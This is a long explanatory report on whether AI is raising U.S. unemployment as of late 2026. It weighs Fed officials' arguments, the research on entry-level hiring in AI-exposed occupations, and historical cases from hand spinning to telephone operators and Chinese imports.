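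Guy Berger, a labor-market analyst, uses this reasoning in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) against forecasts of very fast growth combined with mass unemployment. He thinks they pay too much attention to what AI could produce and too little to who would buy it. He had raised a similar objection in February to a Citrini Research scenario that alarmed investors, asking what the owners of AI agents would do with their money and why their spending would not create jobs (EconReporter Plus, *Waller speech; more on tariff*, 2026).

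Berger is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause unemployment that is as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasts longer. But he expects a great deal of disruption, with some workers taking pay cuts or making costly moves to other jobs. He thinks the disruption will take years, and probably decades, as one occupation after another changes, sometimes quickly.

### AI that can do the new tasks

The formula for architects works only while each plan takes some human time. Suppose AI improves until it does 90 percent of the work, so each architect produces ten times as many plans as originally. With an elasticity of 1.5 and the original assumptions about price, the profession grows to about 3,160 people. If AI then becomes able to do the last 10 percent, firms can sell even more plans without employing any architects. An occupation can therefore grow for years as AI takes over most of its tasks,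 then collapse when AI takes over the rest.

The same problem applies to the whole economy. Saddlemakers could move to making car seats because no machine could do that work as cheaply. Waller's argument holds for AI only if there is still enough work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. That must include most of the new work AI helps create, and AI must not learn this work faster than people can. His figures since 1950 can't test this, because earlier machines couldn't do the work of a new occupation as soon as it appeared.

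In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Yale University economist Pascual Restrepo drops that assumption and models an economy in which AI, given enough computing power, can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, AI takes over every task that growth depends on, and further growth comes from adding computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and the share of national income that goes to workers falls toward zero.

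Even this model does not imply that everyone will be unemployed. People can keep some of the work that growth does not depend on, and a small share of a much larger total income could still be a good living. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns the most, which leaves other tasks to people even if AI could do them better. Computing power was scarce in 2026, when AI companies were bidding up the price of chips.

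This answer is a stronger reason to expect workers to keep their jobs than to keep their current pay. If AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $20, an employer has little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. If the cost falls to $2, she could keep the work only by accepting about $2 an hour, which is below the legal minimum wage and which she would probably refuse. AI might then lower wages and push people out of the labor force, with a smaller rise in measured unemployment.

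Early evidence is mixed. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. These workers were not losing jobs faster than before, but those out of work were taking longer to find new ones. This is a concern for the optimistic view, which relies on people moving to other work. But Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Neither paper shows what would happen if AI could also do most new tasks.

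Waller's argument is persuasive for AI that does part of a job and leaves the rest to people. It is much weaker for AI that can learn new work as quickly as the people it displaces, and neither history nor the data so far rules out such AI.

### What this would mean for rate cuts

If Waller and Berger are right, the FOMC would seldom face the choice Cook described. Most people who lost work to AI would find other jobs, so the natural rate of unemployment would not rise much for long. Berger expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in total unemployment, and rate cuts are well suited to fighting recessions. Waller said that sustained productivity growth above 2 percent tends to raise real incomes without adding to inflation. The greater danger would be that the FOMC blamed AI for unemployment caused by an ordinary recession and cut rates too little.

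Waller's vote in January fits this view. He explained it at the NABE conference, saying that the number of jobs had probably fallen in 2025 and that the labor market was fragile (Waller, 2026, *Labor Market Data*). According to Metals Mine, he also said that demand for workers had weakened more than supply, which implies slack. He thought AI might be holding back hiring, but he still saw a rate cut as a suitable response.

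The problem Cook describes could still arise without mass unemployment if displaced workers took a long time to find new jobs. If AI puts an extra 1 percent of the labor force out of work each year and each person finds another job in three months, the unemployment rate is only about 0.25 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. If the search takes a year, the rate is a full point higher. If the delay comes from a lack of suitable skills, little of that increase is slack that rate cuts could reduce. Waller himself estimates that new jobs might take a couple of years to appear, which is long enough for this to happen.

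## What the labor-market data show

By early December 2026, AI had not visibly raised overall U.S. unemployment. Cook had said in February that it was too early to see such an effect, and unemployment had fallen since then. There was stronger evidence of an effect on people in their early twenties. Employers were hiring them less often for work that AI can do, but economists disagreed about how much of this AI had caused.

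### Overall unemployment

The 4.3 percent unemployment rate that Cook cited comes from a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. The rate stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and fell to 4.0 percent in November. A year earlier, *The Employment Situation* (2025) had put it at 4.6 percent.

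Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. With the revised figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, about the same as over the previous year. A one-month change in payroll jobs has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so the November loss means little on its own.

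The unemployment rate could miss job losses from AI if displaced workers stop looking for work, as Cook said some might. In November the labor force was 1 million smaller than a year earlier. If all those people had stayed in the labor force without finding jobs, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent. That is an extreme assumption, because aging and lower immigration were also shrinking the workforce, and the government's January updates to its population estimates can affect year-to-year comparisons. In October, only 448,000 people had given up looking because they believed there was no work for them.

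Economists disagreed about what the November report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and pointed out that hourly pay had risen only 3 percent in a year, less than prices had. Slow pay growth is hard to reconcile with Weinberg's view, because employers who can't find workers usually offer more. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas described an economy where growth was coming more from productivity and less from hiring. That resembles Cook's scenario, but it does not show that AI was the cause.

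If AI were replacing office workers in large numbers, employment should be falling in the industries that employ most of them. The information industry, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, lost 33,000 jobs from August to October. But professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, gained 269,000 jobs in the year to October.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for disruption by measuring how fast the mix of occupations changes. It adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of workers and nurses rise from 5 to 7 percent, the index is 2 percent. In October 2025 the lab reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than when businesses adopted the internet, and that the faster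 change had begun before ChatGPT. The index can detect large movements between occupations, but it could easily miss trouble among beginners in a few of them.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoffs were also low when Cook spoke. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that U.S. employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 cuts for the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 percent from a year earlier. Much of that fall came from government, which had announced very large cuts in 2025. Excluding government, the total fell by a little under a quarter.

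The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21 percent, which was 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. In November alone the figure was 20,992, over 16 times October's. Most of the companies citing AI in November were outside the technology industry. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans".

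The job cuts attributed to AI in those eleven months equal less than 0.1 percent of the labor force, so they would have raised the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point even if all of them had already happened and nobody had found another job.

The count could be too high, because some announced cuts will take years or never happen, and executives may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. But it also leaves out jobs cut by companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, as the retailers Waller spoke to were doing.

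In an August 2025 survey by the New York Fed, about 40 percent of service firms in its region said they were using AI, but only about 1 percent reported laying anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Around 13 percent expected to do so in the next six. The survey is better than national statistics at identifying AI as the reason for layoffs because it asks the people who made the decision. But it covers only one region, and managers may not know whether they would have hired more people without AI.

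### Recent graduates and coders

Cook's other two signs were higher unemployment among recent college graduates and weaker demand for coders. She gave no figures for either. The New York Fed's unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 reached 5.8 percent in early 2025, the highest since 2021. In October 2026, the rate for workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was only 2.6 percent, but that figure leaves out most new graduates.

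The case that AI is causing recent graduates' difficulties has weakened since Cook spoke. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment had also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The institute concluded that AI was probably not the cause. A general hiring slowdown would hurt both groups, but AI could still be adding to the graduates' difficulties. Fairlie and Wu's comparison of recent graduates with other groups is better evidence against a large AI effect.

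The sign about coders has held up better, at least for beginners. In August 2025, three Stanford economists reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. A year later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) still listed software development among the exposed occupations where young people had lost ground. Technology companies announced 178,450 layoffs in the first eleven months of 2026, more than any other industry and 16 percent more than a year earlier, though those cuts include many people who do not write code.

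### Young workers in exposed occupations

The Stanford study is the most detailed evidence that AI may be affecting entry-level work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores based largely on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes.

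From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall in the exposed occupations is:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19 percent

The first version of the study gave the 13 percent figure that Waller cited, but it used a different method that adjusted for changes at each company. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in eleven months.

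Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from hiring, since those in exposed occupations were not losing or leaving jobs faster than their peers. This fits Kaymak's finding that unemployed people from these occupations were taking longer to find work.

The researchers also used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to see whether people in each occupation mostly handed tasks over to AI or worked on them with its help. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but there was no similar decline where AI mostly helped people do the work. This is some of the best evidence for an AI effect, because high interest rates or a glut of graduates would not obviously produce that pattern.

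A decline of this size may barely show up in national figures. The exposed occupations employed a little over half of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample, so an 11 percent loss there reduced the age group's employment by about 6 percent. The age group makes up less than a tenth of all employees, so the direct loss was under 0.6 percent of total employment. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.

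### Do national data show the same gap?

ADP's sample underrepresents small businesses, overrepresents people in exposed occupations, and leaves out companies founded after the study period began. So Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much faster or slower employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

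| Industries | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give similar results for white-collar industries, where generative AI should matter most, but different results for education, health and government. The national gap across all industries is too small to distinguish from zero. Changes to the Census Bureau's population estimates explain part of the difference, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

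Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, used administrative records that cover far more employers. The records do not list occupations, so he grouped workers by industry and state. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), he found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The fall in hiring began immediately, which is hard to attribute to AI because few companies could have reorganized around ChatGPT within weeks. The *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that, after adjustment, some of the trends may have started before ChatGPT.

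*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same records to compare the recent period with earlier recessions. The table gives its estimates of the change in employment from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, converted to percentages.

| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

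Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 20 percent relative to other industries. For the older group, the relative fall was about 5 percent. Setting one against the other gives:

(0.87 ÷ 1.09) ÷ (1.02 ÷ 1.07) = 0.84, a gap of about 16 percent

This method removes any effect that was the same for younger and older workers in exposed industries. But the same calculation gives gaps of about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for 2008 and 2009, long before generative AI. Young workers in these industries seem to suffer whenever employers cut back. In the earlier downturns, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment held steady or grew slightly.

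Meng and Chen also examined the monthly household survey through September 2026. They found a gap of about 12 percent in national totals, but when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, it shrank to 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The survey has few young people in any one occupation, so results depend heavily on how researchers combine their responses. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) says AI's effects are also hard to isolate in federal statistics because it is entering many kinds of workplaces at once.

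### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so a simple comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT cannot separate the effect of AI from that of higher rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate them by adjusting for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates. The adjustment barely changed the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, their measure of rate sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on software companies that depended on cheap funding.

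Tucker estimated that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025. Lower rates could help reverse that part of the decline, which matters for Cook's argument. Higher rates are a less convincing explanation for later changes, because the employment gap in the ADP data kept widening as rates leveled off and then fell.

Over-hiring during the pandemic accounts for some of the decline. Until mid-2020, employment of young people grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, widening the difference by about 13 percentage points compared with 2018 and 2019. The difference then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 left young workers in the most exposed occupations worse off, relative to those in the least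 exposed, than they had been in 2018 and 2019, which a correction for over-hiring would not predict. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or computer occupations. But unemployment claims show that the risk of losing a job in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so something else was already hurting workers in those occupations.

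A change in tax law is another possible cause. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software research in the year they paid for it. Before the change, a start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States would have owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct only a tenth of their pay in the first year, which left $900,000 of taxable profit and a bill of $189,000. That gave software companies a reason to hire fewer developers, but it would not explain fewer jobs for young customer-service workers. Congress also restored the full deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the employment gap widened over the following year.

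The number of graduates may have grown faster than the number of jobs for them. That could raise graduates' unemployment, but by itself it should not reduce employment in the occupations they enter, because employers with more applicants would normally hire more people at lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found lower employment and little difference in base pay, which looks more like weaker demand, although wages can take a long time to adjust.

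Education complicates their findings most. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a sample that included more recent firms, it fell from 19 to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. If AI is good at textbook knowledge, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. It isn't clear from the data which is right. But young people also lost ground in exposed occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

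A general hiring freeze could produce a similar pattern even without AI. Workers leave the youngest age group when they turn 26. If a company stops hiring, nobody replaces them, while its older age groups still gain workers from the groups below, so the youngest group shrinks fastest. The effect is larger in occupations that people enter at 22, after college, and many of those are exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research that attributes some of the apparent entry-level losses to this effect.

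Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that hiring of young people in exposed occupations fell by more than a hiring freeze would predict. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree. These findings make a hiring freeze less likely to be the full explanation, but a weak job market could still be magnifying the effect of AI.

### Evidence from inside companies

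Studies that compare occupations can adjust only for other possible causes that researchers know how to measure. Company-level studies can do better because they can compare employers that adopted AI with those that did not.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, two Harvard economists, studied résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 U.S. firms. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. After adoption began, junior employment at these companies fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Interest rates and the national economy affect both adopters and non-adopters, so comparing the two groups removes much of their influence.

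Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so differences in hiring between adopters and other companies may partly reflect other causes. Early adopters may have been fast-growing technology firms that hired too many junior workers in 2021, or companies looking for savings because their costs were rising. A study in Denmark, where researchers could also observe AI use at work, found no decline in early-career jobs linked to adoption. Meng and Chen also cite research in which companies that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

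Menaka Hampole and three co-authors used data from 2010 to 2023 to study how companies reallocate work when AI takes over some tasks. They found that demand for an occupation falls as AI's average ability to do its tasks rises, but falls less when that ability is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose AI can do 40 percent of the work in a job with five equal tasks. The employee can move her time to the other three tasks if AI does two completely, but she has no unaffected task to move to if AI does 40 percent of each.

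Total employment hardly changed in their data. Employment in exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations at the same company, but companies that used AI became more productive and hired more people overall. The authors used companies' earlier hiring patterns to predict which companies would become more exposed to AI. This helps separate the effects of AI from those of later events such as the rate increases, provided the earlier patterns did not also affect how companies responded to those events. A larger problem is that the data end about a year after ChatGPT's release, so the results mostly concern earlier and much less capable AI.

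Company data offer the best chance of separating AI from the other explanations, but the existing studies disagree. ADP's records can't resolve this because the company removes employers' names, so researchers can't tell which ones adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did compare occupations within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all its staff equally. Young people in exposed occupations still tended to do worse, but the estimates were less precise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that these estimates became more sensitive to their methods after they improved the data.

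### Offshoring and call centers

Companies may also have moved entry-level work abroad, or stopped hiring beginners because beginners are hard to train remotely. Both are more likely in jobs that people can do from home, and many of those jobs are exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at exposed jobs that usually require someone to be present, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Employment of young workers weakened there too. Another study, using online profiles and job postings, found a much weaker link between AI and junior hiring after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll data, so the studies may disagree because they use different data.

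AI's effect on call-center jobs is harder to isolate, because companies have moved this work abroad for decades and chatbots can now do much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among young workers had fallen in customer support as well as in software development. But U.S. payroll records can't show whether the work went to chatbots or to people in other countries. If companies were only moving the work abroad, the number of these jobs worldwide would not fall.

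A fall in the world total would therefore be evidence that offshoring was not the only cause, but it would not show that AI was the main one, because better websites and weaker business could also reduce the number of calls. A global figure also could not show how many jobs the United States had lost.

Even a real decline in call-center jobs could be hard to notice, because call centers usually have high staff turnover. If they needed 2 percent fewer people each year, they could shrink by leaving some vacancies unfilled. Few of the lost jobs would then appear in layoff announcements, and people who would once have taken them would have to look for work elsewhere.

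## Whether job losses come before new jobs

Cook warned that AI could eliminate old jobs before new ones appear. She did not predict that it would permanently destroy more jobs than it creates. If the losses come first, unemployment can rise for months or years even if enough new jobs eventually arrive. AI has eliminated too few jobs so far to test this directly, so most of the evidence comes from how companies adopt technology and from earlier upheavals.

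### Why either could come first

An employer can cut jobs quickly once a tool works. An insurer whose software reads claims reliably can cancel next year's trainee program in an afternoon. New jobs usually take longer to create because they depend on many people's decisions. Somebody has to think of a service the software makes possible, raise money, find customers and work out which parts of the job still need a person. Colleges can't design a course for that job until employers know what skills they want, and students then need time to finish it.

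But few tools work reliably as soon as a company buys them. Staff have to test them, connect them to older systems and change how the office runs. The people who know the work best are often the ones the tool is meant to replace. Barr noted that in the New York Fed's survey, far more firms using AI planned to retrain their workers than to lay them off. The AI industry also hires builders and electricians long before its data centers save any labor.

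Displaced workers don't have to wait for new occupations, because American employers hire millions of people every month, mostly for existing kinds of work. A claims clerk may be able to move to a hospital's billing office, provided AI is not replacing workers there too.

Sometimes the new jobs come first, because automating one stage of production can create jobs at the next. In the 1780s British factories began to spin cheap yarn, and cloth makers needed many more people to weave it by hand. Allen recounts in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that this "golden age" ended in poverty and unemployment when power looms took over the weaving too.

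### What the 60 percent figure measures

Cook said that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. Her source, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), estimates that about 60 percent of people working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. That is a share of workers rather than occupations, and many of the new titles are specialties within old occupations.

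Americans describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles. When an unfamiliar title keeps turning up, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions of the index and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, "Software applications developer" did not count as new because the index already had "Software developer".

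A job title can enter the index long after people start doing the work. "Sommelier" was added in 2010. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer", one of Cook's examples, did not get its own entry until the 1950 edition.

The index also doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the researchers had to estimate. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, their method counts 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. In a follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues matched workers' own descriptions of their jobs to the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gave about a third. They couldn't extend this count back to 1940 because the Census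 Bureau's occupation codes had changed. Their lower count means the 60 percent figure may be too high, but the newer method is deliberately cautious, and titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers.

Even an exact figure would not show whether Cook is right about timing. The Census Bureau updates the index about once a decade and does not systematically remove job titles that are no longer used, so the index does not show when old jobs disappeared or how long the people who held them waited for other work. A country's share of new work could reach 60 percent over eight decades whether workers changed jobs easily throughout or a generation of them suffered hardship along the way.

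The same research found that new job titles tended to appear where an invention extended what an occupation could offer, as solar panels did for electricians, but not where machines took over an occupation's tasks. Displaced workers may therefore have to look for new work in other occupations. New work also goes disproportionately to people under 30 and to the highly educated. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have a new title than high school graduates of the same age in the same occupation, industry and county. New jobs could arrive soon enough to keep national unemployment low and still do little to help displaced workers who are older or less educated.

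### Spinners and wages in industrial Britain

Around 1770, hand spinning employed 8 percent of Britain's population, or about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. By 1830, machines had raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold. The new textile factories created jobs, but in 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider calls the loss of hand-spinning jobs the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined.

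Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. In an 1834 government survey, 34 percent of the 1,563 parishes that replied had little or irregular work for women, and another 14 percent had none. He also followed a group of places that an earlier writer had visited around 1770. Only one was short of women's work then, but half were by the 1830s. The surveys can't show how much of the shortage came from the loss of spinning, because the population was also growing fast. Still, several parishes mentioned the lost spinning work without being asked, and the shortage lasted for decades.

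Economists more often discuss British wages in this period. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that pay lagged far behind output for sixty years and then overtook it. He named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected both of Allen's figures for the early period. The table shows total growth after inflation.

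| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840, Allen | +46% | +12% |
| 1780–1840, corrected by Crafts | +39% | +18% |
| 1840–1900, Allen | +90% | +123% |

Crafts agreed that wages lagged, but by less than Allen had said. He also found that workers' share of national income hardly changed, because much of the lag came from the falling price of exports such as cotton cloth, which made up a smaller share of what workers bought than of what they produced. Two other wage series that he mentions, but does not prefer, show gains of 35 and 46.5 percent by 1840, which would remove most or all of the lag. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840.

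Population growth also held wages down. It rose from about 0.4 percent a year before 1770 to 1.1 percent over the next half century, and Crafts calculated that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. The wage figures are therefore weak evidence of whether machines destroyed jobs before creating them. What happened to the spinners is much better evidence for Cook's claim, though few technologies have replaced so much work so completely.

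### Telephone operators

In 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and young women connected its calls by plugging wires into switchboards. Over the next twenty years the company installed dial equipment, one city at a time, in more than half the national network. Because the cities switched at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare those that had switched with similar ones that had not.

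After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operators made up only about 2 percent of that group's employment, but turnover was so high that 10 to 15 percent of young women in the peak years might otherwise have started out in the job. Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead, and the researchers found no sign that young women's wages had dropped much. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so employers seem to have found new uses for an existing occupation.

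The women who were already operators did worse. In the working paper behind the article, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) followed them from one census to the next. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Operators who had been over 25 were 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who had jobs had moved to occupations that paid about 5 percent less on average, while similar operators in other cities had moved up by about 8 percent.

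This is the most encouraging historical case for the economy as a whole, but it does not rule out a gap of several years between job losses and new jobs. The employment figures come from censuses ten years apart, so they might not show it if young women struggled for two or three years after a switch and then found work. AT&T also planned the changes well in advance, and local newspapers reported them, which gave girls still in school time to learn to type.

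New jobs did not make up for the lost ones in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where young women's employment fell after the switch to dial telephones. Restaurants and offices needed enough customers to hire the women who would otherwise have become operators, so weak spending can turn a manageable loss of jobs into lasting unemployment.

### American regions hit by Chinese imports

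The surge of Chinese goods into the United States after 2000 is a recent and well-measured case of many similar jobs disappearing quickly, though the cause was imports rather than technology. Its effect on American industry stopped growing around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the places most exposed to it still had lower employment and incomes in 2019.

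Over the whole period, the imports lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. New jobs elsewhere, such as in shops or hospitals, offset little of this loss, and 86 percent of it appeared as a lower overall employment rate (*On the Persistence of the China Shock*). Even after allowing generously for cheaper goods, Autor and colleagues concluded that average real income had probably fallen in a substantial fraction of local areas.

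Later research is more encouraging about the places, but not about the workers. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of individual workers and found that after 2010 the hardest-hit areas added more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. Nearly all of these jobs went to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job. Few former factory workers moved into them. Most stayed in the labor market as they aged but did not fully recover their lost earnings.

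The number of jobs in these areas recovered, but the share of people with jobs stayed low (*Places versus People*). For example, a town where 6,000 of 10,000 adults work might lose 500 factory jobs and later gain 600 others, while its adult population grows to 11,000. More people would have jobs than at the start, but the employment rate would have dropped from 60 to about 55 percent.

AI might do less local damage than foreign competition did. A company that saves money with AI can lower its prices, expand or raise pay, while a factory that loses its customers to a foreign competitor has no such savings. The office workers most exposed to AI also tend to live in large cities with many other employers. But new jobs in a city help displaced workers only if they can get them, and most of the former factory workers could not.

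### What laid-off workers and new graduates lose

Economists have found similar losses among laid-off workers in general. In a study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving employees who left struggling companies. Years later, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they could have expected in their old jobs. Much of what a long-serving employee knows is useful mainly to her old employer, and she has to start again near the bottom elsewhere.

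Laid-off workers lose more earnings when jobs are scarce. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated that men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If AI displaced many people at once, each would probably lose more than if the layoffs were spread over a longer period.

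Barr warned that "the short run may have long-term consequences" for young workers who can't start their careers because of AI. He cited research by Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz on Canadians who left college in a recession. They earned less than people who graduated in better times for about ten years, partly because they began at lower-paying companies and took time to move to better ones.

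That way of recovering may be less available to graduates whose difficulties come from AI. After a recession, good employers start hiring junior accountants and programmers again. But if AI has permanently replaced the junior work, graduates have no obvious way into these professions, even in a strong economy.

### The productivity J-curve

Barr described a dip and later rise in manufacturers' productivity, which economists call the J-curve because it looks roughly like a J on a chart. This pattern also affects when jobs are lost.

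Suppose a company sells 100 units a year and needs 100 people to make them. It adopts AI, and for two years it needs another 10 people to clean up its records, retrain staff and fix mistakes. The AI saves a little labor in the second year and much more after that.

| Stage | People making the product | People on the changeover | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
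| First year | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Second year | 95 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Afterward | 80 | 0 | 1.25 |

Employment at this company rises from 100 to 110, then falls to 80. The company adds jobs first and cuts them when the productivity gain arrives. If most companies behaved this way, AI would at first increase demand for workers, and the unemployment that Cook feared would come later.

But managers who expect to need only 80 people in three years may stop hiring trainees now and bring in contractors for the changeover. Young people would then lose opportunities before AI had made the company any more productive. That would fit the American economy of 2026, when entry-level hiring was weak in occupations exposed to AI and Warsh still saw no decisive break in productivity growth. A slow economy can also lead companies to stop hiring, however, so the weak hiring doesn't prove that managers were planning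 ahead for AI.

The J-curve also helps explain the inflation part of Cook's warning. In the first year, the company in the example pays 110 people to produce what 100 used to, so its costs rise. In Miami, Cook called the gap between AI's costs and its benefits a "dynamic inconsistency problem", meaning that the costs might come first. Economists normally use that phrase for a plan that looks best today but that people will want to abandon later. Events since then, such as price increases linked to data-center construction, have supported her on inflation more than on jobs.

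Nobody knows how long the dip from AI will last. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the large gains did not appear until the second half of the 1990s.

### How fast AI is spreading

Measures of AI adoption differ widely, mainly because they count different things. The Census Bureau estimated that 17 percent of businesses used AI in December 2025. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large companies that year, 88 percent used it in at least one part of the business, which could mean only that one department was trying a chatbot. The share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025.

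Official figures may understate AI use, because some employees use it without telling their managers. They may also overstate lasting use, because some companies have tried AI and given up. Barr described the Fed's experience as typical of many businesses. In a project to update hundreds of databases, AI tools halved the time needed. Savings like that don't threaten many jobs until a company can repeat them across most of its work.

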